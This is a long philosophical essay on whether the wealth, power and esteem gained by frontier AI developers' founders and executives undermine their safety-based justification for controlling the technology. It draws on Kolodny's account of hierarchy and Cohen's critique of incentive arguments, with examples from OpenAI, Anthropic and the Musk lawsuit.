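# Whether profit and prestige undermine AI developers' safety justifications for holding power

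## The safety case for a few companies controlling advanced AI, and what those companies gain

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI systems of the day. A handful of companies, the developers, build it. They include OpenAI, which opened the market with ChatGPT in 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google. A developer's holders are the founders, executives, directors and controlling shareholders who control it. They decide what its systems learn to do, who may use them and when a new one comes out. Some holders defend their control by arguing that it makes everyone safer. That control has also made several of them extremely rich, and it brings them power and admiration. Whether these rewards undermine the defence is a question partly for moral and political philosophy and partly for the study of how people judge when they have something at stake.

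The defence, or safety justification, has a simple general form:

1. Frontier AI is dangerous.
2. It is safer in a few careful hands than in many hands or careless ones.
3. The hands that hold it now are careful.
4. So these people are justified in controlling it.

Leaders of AI companies have made parts of this argument in public. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as its focus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In a video for investors, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to address the risks "very carefully" while bringing the benefits and having "a viable business at the same time" (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Vanity Fair* that the company will put its mission before its share price, and that if the price drops, "then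 it falls", as Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*.

The premises are different kinds of claims. The claim that frontier AI is dangerous is about a technology, and outsiders can examine it. The claim that it is safer in a few hands is a comparison, and its strength depends on the alternative: many competing companies, a public agency, an international body, or a world that builds such systems later or never. Developers often have mainly one alternative in mind, that somebody worse would lead if they did not. The claim that the people now in control are careful is usually made by those people themselves. The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that making everyone safer is enough to entitle some people to this much power over the rest.

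The four lines include nothing about money, and they would be the same whether the holders earned a civil servant's salary or owned a tenth of a trillion-dollar company.

### Why unequal power needs a defence

It is not obvious that an AI developer that breaks no law and sells something useful owes more justification for its power than any other business. One argument that it does is that concentrated power tends to cause harm, so those who hold it should explain why theirs will not. The philosopher Niko Kolodny gives a different reason in *The Pecking Order* (2023), which is that people have a "claim against inferiority", a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, whether or not harm follows.

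Kolodny argues for it case by case. He takes a familiar conviction, for instance that officials should not use their offices corruptly or that racial discrimination is wrong, and tries to explain it with the two ideas that political philosophers normally use. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of the book, Sharp (2023) describes these as claims to improvement (that others should make our situation better when this would not burden them unduly) and rights against invasion (limits on what others may do to us). Each time, these ideas leave part of the conviction unexplained, and Kolodny conjectures that an objection to hierarchy explains the rest.

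Kolodny's central case is the state. He thinks that even if a state shared benefits and burdens fairly, left everyone better off and never used force, people would still want to know by what right it rules them. They would be troubled that the state has vast and inescapable power over them and yet is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

Applying this to companies as well as states takes some argument, because a customer who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude, whereas nobody can easily leave the reach of every state, and Kolodny holds that power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But customers who switch are still exposed to every developer's decisions. If frontier AI is as dangerous as developers claim when they justify their power, a bad accident would harm even people who never opened an account with any of them. The danger they cite in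 their defence therefore also increases the need for one, which would be much smaller if their products were harmless.

A gap in power is not always an objectionable hierarchy. Sharp explains that, for Kolodny, certain "tempering factors" make a disparity count less as a relation of inferiority, or not at all. Some limit the power itself, so that it covers only certain matters or settings, or people can avoid it without losing anything. When these limits are not enough, Kolodny looks to Impersonal Justification (roughly, the power belongs to an office that serves impersonal reasons), Least Discretion (office-holders use no more discretion than those reasons require), Equal Influence (everyone subject to the power has the same opportunity to influence how it is used), and further factors that protect equality among citizens.

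Equal Influence is the hardest of these for a developer to claim. The public elects nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Citizens have some indirect influence, because elected governments can regulate developers, but the law leaves many decisions to those who hold power. A developer's case therefore depends mostly on Impersonal Justification and Least Discretion. The safety justification bears most directly on Impersonal Justification, since it offers an impersonal reason for holding power.

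A small example shows the difference between personal and impersonal reasons. Suppose a woman in a block of flats proposes that she alone should keep the key to the boiler room. She might point out that she is a heating engineer and that the boiler is dangerous in untrained hands. That reason is impersonal, because the building's safety counts the same whoever lives there. Any neighbour can accept it, and if a better engineer moved in, it would be a reason to give the newcomer the key. Or she might say that she likes to store her bicycles in the boiler room. That reason is personal, because it depends on her own interest and gives her neighbours no reason to go without a key. She can have both kinds of reason at once.

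Sharp admires Kolodny's book but objects that it leaves claims against inferiority without a deeper ground. Claims to improvement rest on interests that everyone recognises, such as leading a flourishing life, but Kolodny names no comparable interest behind the claim not to be placed beneath someone. That claim also covers both being in another's power and being held in lower regard, and Sharp asks why these belong together and why the same conditions should answer both. Sharp suspects that Kolodny regards the claims as basic. Sharp grants that justification has to stop somewhere and admits to not knowing what a deeper account would look like.

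Kolodny has a partial answer, since the case is meant to be cumulative. A reader who rejects claims against inferiority must find another explanation for each of three convictions, that corruption is wrong, that discrimination is wrong and that the state needs to be justified, or give them up. This is a serious challenge to the sceptic, but it does not show that the single explanation is right. The objection still matters for AI, where the same few people are acquiring both power and regard, because someone could think that only the power needs a justification.

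Even without settling that dispute, a reader who cares only about results has a reason to look at what the holders gain. The premises of the safety justification are judgments, many of them forecasts, about matters that outsiders find hard to check, such as whether a model is safe enough to release or whether a three-month delay would help. The people best placed to judge often stand to make a great deal of money from one of the answers. If gain distorts their judgment, their control may be less safe than they sincerely believe, in which case the arrangement fails by the standard of results alone.

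### What the holders gain

Gain here means anything the companies receive from controlling advanced AI. It comes as money, power over others and esteem, and only the money is easy to count.

Investors now value each of the two leading independent developers at more than a trillion dollars. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. On 20 November, with the price at about $85, Quiroz-Gutierrez put the company's value at around $1.1 trillion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the shares were 45% above the offer price by 4 December, which would make the company worth roughly $1.55 trillion on the same share count. Estimates vary with the share count used, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price.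 OpenAI is still private, so its value is set by what investors agree to in each funding round. The latest round values it at $1.25 trillion, but OpenAI has had trouble filling it. It cut its target from about $30 billion to at most $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion by the start of November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

These prices reflect current revenue and hopes of more. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Straits Times. OpenAI's annualized revenue, an informal measure that projects a recent period's sales over twelve months, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below what the company had expected, Forlini reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The OpenAI figure should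 be treated with caution, because earlier reports had put it $20 billion higher, as Mills (2026) noted in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, though the two companies may not count sales in the same way.

Shareholders in these companies have gained mainly from rising share prices, not yet from revenue. OpenAI, for example, expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. Anthropic's shares have risen fast, and each of its seven co-founders owns between 237 and 241 million of them. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave the value of each fortune in October, before the listing. At the early December price, each holding is worth about $29 billion. Most of this wealth is on paper, but each founder also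 sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. All seven have promised 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy, but the promise is not legally binding.

At OpenAI the money is less evenly spread. *Forbes* estimates the fortune of Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, at $25.5 billion (Park, 2026, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*). *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Forbes* ranking, attributes nearly all of it to a stake of just under 3% in OpenAI. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and has about $3.3 billion.

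Huxiu also describes a page from Brockman's private diary, written in August 2017 when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, on which he asked what would bring him $1 billion. The page became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit model. Brockman testified that he had wanted his work on OpenAI to be worth something. The jury rejected the suit because Musk had brought it too late. The diary makes it hard to argue that the money came as a surprise, but it has no bearing on whether frontier AI is dangerous or who would handle it best.

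Altman's position shows that money is not the only thing to gain. He has no shares, but as chief executive he still directs one of the most important companies in the world. Control can also exceed ownership. By Quiroz-Gutierrez's figures, Anthropic's founders together own about 13% of the company by value but hold a majority of the shareholder votes. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Wealth can also buy influence outside the company, which is why Kolodny thinks a democracy must limit inequality of wealth.

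Power complicates the argument because it is both a reward and the thing that the safety justification defends. A law or a contract could in principle take the money away from the holders and leave them in control, but taking away all their power would end that control.

Esteem is the hardest gain to measure. Brockman's fortune made him the highest new entrant on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, in 45th place, but that rank reflects only a little of the esteem at stake. Amodei told investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles" in which humanity solves problems that have defeated it for millennia. Whoever led the company that did this could expect a place in history, which some people want more than another billion dollars. Esteem is also easy to lose. The Milwaukee Sun mentions a backlash against the AI industry in the November midterm elections, so AI leaders can be admired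 by investors and colleagues while facing considerable public hostility.

These rewards raise three questions about the four-line argument. Do they make the safety justification, which is offered in everyone's name, partly a defence of the interests of those who control AI? Do they change how far anyone should believe it, given that the people making the judgments also stand to gain? And can institutions remove the problem by separating control of AI from what people gain by controlling it?

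## When gain turns a public justification into a private one

A person can gain from holding power and still have a reason for holding it that is valid for everyone. The heating engineer who keeps the boiler-room key may charge her neighbours a fee, but the boiler is just as dangerous in untrained hands either way. Her case for keeping the key would change only if it came to depend on the fee. Telling when a developer's case has changed in this way requires an exact account of what an impersonal case is.

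Kolodny sets out the principle of Impersonal Justification in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a paper he wrote while *The Pecking Order* was still in progress. It applies to offices, by which he means arrangements in which someone makes certain decisions, by certain processes, with certain effects on other people. In the circumstances, an office must serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative would, and better than any alternative without a similar inequality of power. An office therefore does not meet this standard if a more equal arrangement would serve those reasons equally well.

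Kolodny tests whether a reason is impersonal by looking for the word "my", which can add no weight to the case for one person's power over another. A parent may give her time to her own child and none to yours, and you may have no complaint, because "she is my daughter" is a good reason in private life. But it is no reason to give the parent power over you, even if every parent has a reason of this kind. Impersonally, it matters only that some child gets attention, and that does not favour her child over yours.

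The test counts the holders' own interests, but gives them no more weight than anyone else's. Amodei's fortune counts as a benefit to one person. For Kolodny, the main impersonal reason is to improve everyone's situation as far as fairness to others allows. Enriching a few dozen people adds little to a case that has to hold for everyone.

Least Discretion requires a similar comparison for each freedom of decision. Office-holders should not use a freedom if they could serve the office's reasons just as well without it. James Wilson, reviewing Kolodny's book, calls this requirement "seemingly anodyne" but thinks it has real consequences, for instance in explaining what is wrong with corruption.

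Together the two conditions separate an office from the person in it. Kolodny holds that only another human being can be someone's superior. In his example, nobody ranks below Procter & Gamble. By the same reasoning, nobody ranks below OpenAI, though a person could rank below Altman or Brockman. If an office serves only impersonal reasons, and its occupant uses no more discretion than those reasons require, people are subject to the office and not, or less so, to the occupant. Gain threatens this separation because it goes to the occupant.

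Kolodny writes mainly about state officials and bosses, who give orders, and AI developers don't give orders to most people. But unequal power, as he defines it, also includes the ability to withhold goods from people or to shape their environment, and developers can do both. So they need a reason for their office to exist. Kolodny takes the reason for bosses from economics. No contract can cover everything a firm will need its workers to do, so it is cheaper for someone to decide as things come up, and everyone may benefit from the savings. Even then, a boss may not ask workers to risk their lives for slightly cheaper fish, because the savings matter only as part of the public interest. For the holders of frontier AI, the safety justification has to supply the reason for the office.

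### The bribed official and the car wash

Kolodny's corrupt official, Grafton, can make a good decision or a great one, and someone offers him a bribe to settle for the good one. Private citizens often don't do what is best for the public because it would cost them income, and it would be harsh to blame them. Yet nobody thinks the money Grafton would lose by refusing the bribe excuses him for taking it. Both cases involve a conflict between the public interest and someone's income, so the difference must come from Grafton's public office.

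Grafton owes the Duty to Execute, a duty to take due care to decide well for the public. Kolodny derives it from Impersonal Justification. If an occupant's income can influence decisions, the office serves the public less well than it would without that influence, so it fails the comparison with alternatives.

If the two options are equally good for the public and Grafton takes money to choose one, that is still corruption, even though he was free to choose either and nobody is worse off than they were entitled to be. Kolodny explains this by the Duty to Exclude, a duty not to use an office for improper reasons, which follows from Least Discretion. Grafton does not need to be open to bribes to serve the public, so being open to them is excess discretion even when it does no harm.

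Kolodny makes the same point about a company with his Car Wash case. A boss has enough business reason to dismiss an employee and enough to keep him, so neither decision would wrong the employee. The boss tells him to wash the boss's car or lose his job. If anything, the employee is better off than if he had been fired outright, since he now has a way to stay. The threat is still wrong, because a clean car has nothing to do with why firms have bosses. Schmidtz describes corruption similarly in *An Anatomy of Corruption*: an official receives discretion to carry out a responsibility to others and uses it for a personal agenda.

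The chief executive of a developer could break either duty. She would break the Duty to Execute if, to avoid spoiling a share sale, she released a model that needed another month of testing. Suppose two release dates are equally safe and equally good for customers, and she picks the one that will raise the price of her own shares just before she sells them. She would then break the Duty to Exclude, even though no user could point to any harm. Outsiders would find the second breach much harder to prove. They can judge the Duty to Execute by looking at the decision and the facts behind it, but the Duty to Exclude concerns her motives, and philosophers disagree about how much motives should matter.

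### From gain to a personal justification

With these definitions, the argument that gain undermines the safety justification looks like this:

1. The holders have much more power over other people than those people have over them, and no other tempering factor makes up for it.
2. People therefore have a complaint against this power unless it has an Impersonal Justification.
3. The holders gain from having the power.
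4. If people gain from having power, the justification for their power is at least partly personal.
5. So the holders' power has no Impersonal Justification, and the complaint stands.

A defender of the developers could dispute the first premise. Kolodny counts in a company's favour that it is subject to democratic law and that its bosses and workers are otherwise equal citizens, but this helps a developer only to the extent that the law actually governs what it does.

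Tempering comes in degrees, though the second premise makes it sound all-or-nothing. A developer that nearly meets the test may therefore face only a weak complaint. Other considerations can also outweigh a complaint, so even the full conclusion would not show that the holders must give up control immediately.

The third premise is plainly true, and the fourth is the main problem. It would count against every judge who draws a salary and enjoys being a judge. A benefit can result from an arrangement without being one of the reasons that justify it. A justification is personal when it depends on the benefit going to these people in particular. Whether it does depends on whether the gain is a by-product, a means, a condition or a ground.

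Gain is a by-product when the case for someone's power would be just as good without it. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when a court dismissed Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its latest funding round values it at almost $400 billion more. The rise made shareholders such as Brockman richer on paper, but it gave nobody a new reason to think that OpenAI should or should not control its models. Such a by-product does not change an impersonal justification, though it may be a reason to trust the judgment of those who hold power less.

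Gain is a means when the purpose requires it. OpenAI says its founders estimated in 2017 how much computing power advanced AI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They thought a nonprofit couldn't raise that much, so they would need a for-profit company. Investors expect a return, and their return is a means to the mission. This reasoning is impersonal because it doesn't matter who gets the return as long as somebody's money buys the computers. But it supports only as much gain as the mission requires, and anything beyond that is surplus gain. It also supports gain for the investors who supply the capital more strongly than gain for founders who happen to hold shares.

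Gain can do damage even when it is only a means to something else. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* contrasts bribery with campaign fundraising, which serves a legitimate function but can undermine the institution that relies on it. A developer's fundraising is more like campaign fundraising than bribery. It would be silly to object to it just because money changes hands, and anyone who wants to end it has to find the money somewhere else.

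The 2017 negotiations at OpenAI are another example of gain as a condition, at least on OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in the new for-profit company. OpenAI rejected these terms. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed and deserved the majority stake, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Elon Musk sought $80B for Mars colonization, OpenAI president says in trial* reports that Brockman repeated the Mars claim in court.

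All of this comes from Musk's opponents in a lawsuit. In his own court filing, Musk says he insisted that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. He also accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), but the court never decided whether they had.

Suppose Musk was the safest person to lead OpenAI and would have left unless he got a majority stake. His colleagues would then have had an impersonal reason to agree to it, which is everyone's safety. Musk could not have offered that reason on his own behalf in the same way, because it held only as long as he insisted on the stake, and he could have stopped insisting. Kolodny's definition compares an office with its alternatives "against the relevant background", which leaves open whether that background includes the holder's own demands.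 The case of Grafton suggests that it does not. An official who decides well only when paid cannot argue that paying him is the best option available, since he could decide well without payment.

It also matters whether someone makes the demand before or after gaining control of dangerous systems. A scientist who turns down a job at a developer because the salary is too low does nothing wrong, since private citizens may, within limits, put their own income ahead of the public interest. Someone who already controls dangerous systems and will be careful with them only for more money is in Grafton's position. Musk was somewhere in between in 2017, because he sat on the board of the nonprofit whose for-profit company he wanted to own.

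Gain is a ground for holding power when someone offers it as the reason to hold it. According to The American Bazaar, Altman testified that his co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and that Musk answered with something like "maybe it should pass to my children". If Musk said this and meant it, his answer is almost exactly Kolodny's example of the parent. His children might be the most careful people available, but then their care would be the reason to choose them, and that reason would apply equally to anyone else's children who were as careful.

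The Mars city is harder to classify. If such a city would be good for humanity, there is an impersonal reason to pay for it. The justification becomes private when it assumes that Musk has to own the company that pays. To test whether it depends on his ownership, we could ask if he would have been content for someone else to control an equally safe OpenAI and give $80 billion to the same city.

Brockman's diary is evidence of a motive. It would make OpenAI's public case a private one only if that case relied on his getting rich, and the published case doesn't. The fourth premise is therefore true when gain is a ground of the justification, or when it is a condition set by the same holder who is defending the arrangement. It is false when gain is a by-product or a means that the purpose really needs.

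### When the holders are sincere

A developer could pass all of this and still fail Impersonal Justification, which depends on what other arrangements are possible as well as on the people in charge. If a less unequal arrangement would be just as safe, the developer's arrangement fails, even if its holders are all sincere, never think about the money, and gain only as a by-product.

Excess money and excess power are unjustified for different reasons. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold shares worth roughly $200 billion. Ignoring what they have promised to give away, we can compare the company with an imaginary second Anthropic that is just as safe and has the same people in control, but gives each founder $100 million and the public the rest. The founders' formal power is the same in both companies, so the rule that favours more equal arrangements does not decide between them. But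 an office must also serve impersonal reasons at least as well as any alternative does. The founders' interests count no more than anyone else's, and $200 billion would almost certainly do more good spread over many people than divided among seven. The real company therefore fails the comparison. This result assumes that the second company is just as safe. It could be different if the founders would have been less careful, or would never have started the company, without the incentive of more than $100 million each.

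To test for excess power, imagine that the founders keep their fortunes but an independent regulator, answerable to an elected government, decides when a model is safe enough to release. If this is as safe as leaving the decision to the founders, then, other things being equal, they lose their claim to make it, because the arrangement with less unequal power is preferable when both are equally safe.

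It is hard to know whether equal safety is available in practice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if the cost of building frontier AI rises to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, only big technology companies, national governments, or an American-led partnership between allied states and companies will be able to afford it. It objects to the company option because, after a certain stage, a private actor would be making decisions that could affect all of humanity, with little guarantee that it would share the benefits broadly.

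*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines one alternative, a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The report suggests that private companies may be unable to keep very powerful systems safe and secure. It also warns that a central project without enough caution and security could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

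A government project would presumably remove most of the financial gain, since officials draw salaries. It would not obviously make power more equal, and might make it less equal by giving one group the power that several companies now share. If so, a developer would only have to match the project's safety. Tighter regulation of the existing companies is harder for them to argue against. It would reduce their discretion without requiring anyone to build a new laboratory, and to defend that discretion they would have to show that regulation makes AI less safe.

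Philip Pettit, whose republican theory of freedom is the main rival to Kolodny's view, would require more than good conduct and a favourable comparison. In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft reply to Kolodny, Pettit (2026) takes the basic wrong to be domination, meaning one agent's power to interfere at will in another's choices, even if the agent never uses it. In his example, an employer could fire staff for speaking about the government but lets them speak. The staff are still not free, because they speak only with the employer's permission. Gain hardly matters on this view. A founder who took no salary, disliked fame and used her power perfectly would still dominate people if only her own will kept her from interfering in their important choices.

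Kolodny objects that nobody could ever escape domination of this kind, because everyone else could always join forces against you, and any institution strong enough to stop them could join in too. He thinks that when people resent a master who spares them because it pleases him, they resent his actual reason, which is improper, so the Duty to Exclude can explain their resentment. Pettit's standard is less extreme than this objection suggests. He accepts that no one can have complete protection, and asks for enough security that people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Evidence that those who hold power at a developer use it properly would do a good deal to answer the complaint on Kolodny's view, but little on Pettit's until somebody outside the company could stop them.

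### Valliere's two objections

Valliere (2025), in *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, a doctoral dissertation that defends anarchism, thinks Kolodny has not noticed how demanding his own comparison is. Valliere calls it a "fairly explosive stipulation" and complains that Kolodny mentions it casually and never returns to it. If the comparison is taken seriously, anyone who defends a hierarchy must show that nothing less hierarchical would do as well, and Valliere thinks Kolodny just assumes this. Valliere likens the assumption to a common defence of the state, that it works better than anything else. Following the philosopher Paul McLaughlin, he objects that that defence assumes what we know works better than what we do not know.

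Developers are very vulnerable to this objection. Nobody has run an international laboratory for frontier AI, so a developer's claim that one would be less safe is a forecast.

A defender of Kolodny could reply that an untried alternative counts as equally good only if someone describes it and gives grounds for expecting it to work. Tempering factors also work in combination. Sharp reads Kolodny's defence of representative democracy as relying on equal influence together with limits on officials' discretion and other conditions, so a state that cannot prove it is the best possible arrangement still has other answers to its citizens' complaint. This reply is sound, but it helps states more than developers, because developers can hardly appeal to equal influence. A developer that cannot show it is better than the alternatives therefore has much less to say in answer to the complaint against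 it.

Valliere also argues that improving one office at a time leaves the larger system unchanged. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, answers a similar criticism from the philosopher Sofia Alexandratos. He replies that his theory already supports a complaint if some people have more influence than others over the social frameworks everyone lives within, or if those frameworks give some people more power. On this reading, people could object to a competition between developers that leaves a handful of founders with enormous power, even if they found nothing wrong with how any single developer behaved.

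Valliere also objects that no one can cleanly separate an office from its occupant. People are what they repeatedly do, so someone who holds an office for years makes it part of their identity and takes its habits into the rest of life. Organisations also tend to expand their missions, which makes it hard to say how much discretion a mission requires. This account seems to fit what could happen to a founder who has spent a decade building a company and owes their fortune and reputation to it.

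But a legal separation can exist even where a psychological one does not. Thorburn (2020), in *Policing and public office*, uses the idea of office to explain how police officers can have special powers without being a superior class of people. The powers belong to the office, which continues when an officer leaves. Officers may use them only for the purposes of the office, and the law examines their reasons as well as their actions. Many offices also require special training or an oath, or ban certain other jobs, which helps keep private interests out of official decisions. Valliere's point about habit is a good argument for safeguards like these, but it does not refute Kolodny, who claims only that the power belongs to the office "to the extent possible".

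Thorburn's contrast between offices and private property makes the reply less helpful to developers. The rules of ownership let owners use their property for perverse or arbitrary reasons without explaining themselves. A company director holds an office, but a private one, meant to serve shareholders' interests. A controlling block of shares, such as the one Anthropic's co-founders hold together, is property. Unless some other rule prevents it, its owners can vote for reasons of safety, money or pride without telling anyone which, and they can leave the shares to their children.

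## Profit as a necessary incentive

The most direct defence of developers profiting from their power is that safety costs money. A developer needs investors, who expect a return, and researchers, whom its rivals also want to hire. It also needs successful products, because governments and competitors listen more closely to a company at the frontier than to one that only gives advice. On this view, profit is a means to safety, because if nobody could profit, careful people would have no capital, staff or influence, and everyone would be less safe.

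For decades, political philosophers have debated a very similar defence of high pay, and their arguments help show which gains the AI developers' defence covers.

### Rawls's argument for incentives

The liberal political philosopher John Rawls thought that talent is largely luck and gives nobody a basic claim to more money. But his "difference principle" permits economic inequalities that benefit the worst off (or, on a more generous reading, do not harm them). High pay might meet this condition by drawing able people into more productive work, which creates jobs and tax revenue. Rawls's own example is the entrepreneur, whose hope of getting rich may lead to projects that help the working class in the long run.

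The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examines this reasoning through a British tax cut. In 1988 the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders could argue as follows:

1. Economic inequality is acceptable when it makes the worst-off people materially better off.
2. At a top rate of 40%, talented rich people produce more than they would at 60%, and the worst off benefit.
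3. So the top rate should stay at 40%.

The developers' defence has the same structure, with everyone's safety in place of the income of the poorest. Its second premise is that investors, researchers and founders would do less to make AI safe if they gained less from it.

Cohen does not dispute the second premise of the tax argument. He asks why it is true.

### The kidnapper's argument

Suppose someone argues that children should be with their parents, that a kidnapper will not return a child unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. This may be good advice from a family friend. If the kidnapper makes the same argument to the parents, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he ought to be ashamed to make it, because he makes the second premise true by refusing to return the child without payment.

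Cohen uses the kidnapper case to introduce what he calls the interpersonal test, which asks whether an argument for a policy could still justify it when any member of society put it to any other. He does not think that well-paid people are as bad as kidnappers, but he thinks the tax argument fails when the rich put it to the poor. A poor person can ask the rich why they would work less if taxed at 60%, when they would still be much better off than she is. They cannot answer that the inequality is necessary to help her, since only their own decision to work less makes it necessary.

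People often avoid the question by talking about themselves in the third person. Cohen's example is British academics who want higher salaries because of better offers overseas. They say "Academics will go abroad", not "We'll go abroad".

The rich might answer that they cannot work as hard for less. Cohen thinks this is mostly false, but at a seminar after the lectures, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that some people may need a large reward to do their best work, just as some runners need competition to achieve their fastest times. Cohen admitted that he had not ruled this out. But he pointed out that the runner wants to excel or to impress people, and that such motives can produce enormous effort without money. An AI founder who needs a prize to work well may therefore not need a financial one.

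Cohen's target is people who could do the work for less and still live better than most people, but refuse to. He excludes people whose jobs are so gruelling that they would otherwise be worse off than others, since extra pay only makes up for the burden. He also excludes people who would work just as hard for less, since they are bluffing and the second premise is false.

Cohen distinguishes two senses of "necessary". He imagines being a doctor who could earn £40,000 a year at a hospital, when about £15,000 would cover what he needs to do the job and compensate him for any special burdens. If he refuses to work for less than £40,000, the hospital has to pay it to hire him, so the whole salary is necessary in a lax sense. Only the £15,000 is necessary in a strict sense, because the need for the rest comes from his own choice. Cohen argues that people who sincerely accepted Rawls's difference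 principle would apply the strict sense to themselves.

Cohen grants that parents may be right to pay a kidnapper, and that a government may be right to keep taxes low if talented people really would withdraw their work otherwise. He calls this "damage limitation". The public can have a good reason to accept a bargain even when the people who insist on it have no good reason for insisting.

### What Cohen's critics say

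Cohen accepts that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even when this leaves the badly off worse off than they need be. He thinks this permission is too modest to justify great inequality. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, replies that anyone who allows room for self-interest must also allow it for love, particular moral duties and other worthwhile aims. In his example, Paul earns $30,000 running a small restaurant while his brother Peter keeps house for them both. Paul would like to be a doctor in a poor area, but will do it only for $100,000, because on less than that Peter could not pursue his ambition to be a musician. Paul's motive is fairness rather than greed, since he thinks it would be unfair to follow an even better dream while his brother gives up his.

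Estlund's argument works well for salaries like Paul's. It is much harder to apply to an Anthropic founder's fortune, because hardly any obligation to a relative costs billions. Estlund also does not defend unlimited self-seeking. He suggests that political equality may restrict wealth more tightly than the difference principle does, because rich people can use their money to overwhelm everyone else's political influence.

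Another reply appeals to the freedom to choose one's work. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, discusses Cohen's example of Sarah, who would most like to be a doctor on £50,000, would next prefer to be a gardener on £20,000, and would least like to be a doctor on £20,000. If everyone earns £20,000 and Sarah follows her preferences, she gardens and the community loses a doctor. So it seems impossible to have equal pay, the best result for everyone and free choice of occupation together. Rawls gave up equality, according to *Solving which trilemma?*, whereas Cohen thought people could keep all three, because Sarah could freely decide, out of moral conviction, to be a doctor for £20,000.

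Lang thinks Cohen assumes what he has to prove. Cohen says that if a moral rule against murder does not objectionably limit our freedom, neither does a moral rule against inequality. Lang points out that one could defend a moral rule against sex before marriage in the same way. Part of what is wrong with that rule is that it would take away people's freedom, so we have to consider this loss before deciding whether the rule is a genuine moral demand. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, also defends incentive pay by appealing to people's freedom to choose their work, and argues that those who accept such pay can justify doing so to their fellow citizens.

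I find Lang's objection convincing as far as Sarah is concerned.

The extra £30,000 makes up for work she likes less, but a founder who would rather build AI than do anything else, even for a hundredth of the money, has nothing to be compensated for.

Another reply is that Rawls meant his principle to apply to a society's main institutions, such as its tax system, and not to each person's choices. Someone who pays the taxes a just society sets would then have met the principle's requirements. But a review of Cohen's later book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, notes that Rawls left room for other principles of justice that apply to individuals. He may therefore not have approved of people using rare talents to get as much as they can. Scheffler (2006), in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?*, defends Rawls's focus on institutions but similarly denies that it permits unrestrained selfishness. The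 reply also depends on just institutions being in place, so a founder can hardly rely on it where the law still leaves the important decisions to the company.

### Investors, employees and founders

In his lectures, Cohen discusses pay for talent and deliberately leaves out returns on capital, so applying his test to investors extends it. A pension fund, for example, might buy shares in a developer only if it expects a normal return for the risk. The fund has pensioners to pay and has never said that AI safety is its purpose. It resembles the foreign bankers in one of Cohen's examples, whose reactions British governments had to take into account but whom nobody expected to act for Britain's good. The developer can honestly tell the public that it has to pay such investors the return needed to attract their money, but anything above that is a windfall.

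A researcher with a better offer elsewhere is more like Cohen's academics. If she says that researchers will leave unless the company pays more, a colleague can ask whether she would leave, and why. She may have a good reason, such as a family to support, exhausting hours or other work she would enjoy more. Her case is weaker if she joined because she thought safety mattered most, but would now move to a more careless company for a somewhat larger fortune. Her manager, though, has to take her other offers as given, much as the parents have to take the kidnapper's demand.

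Founders who say safety is their purpose are in the hardest position. In the third person, their argument is that careful people will not build AI unless they can become very rich. In the first person, it becomes: "Everyone's safety matters most. I will do less for it unless I receive billions. So you should let me receive billions." Cohen observes that the more sincerely someone believes the first premise of such an argument, the less willing they should be to make the second one true. The pension fund avoids this problem because it never claimed that everyone's safety matters most.

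A founder can reply that he would have done the work for far less. This may well be true, and it is to his credit, but it means his fortune was not a necessary incentive. Altman runs OpenAI without directly owning any of its shares, which gives this reply some support. But his case is weak evidence about other founders, because he was already rich and the job brings him power and fame.

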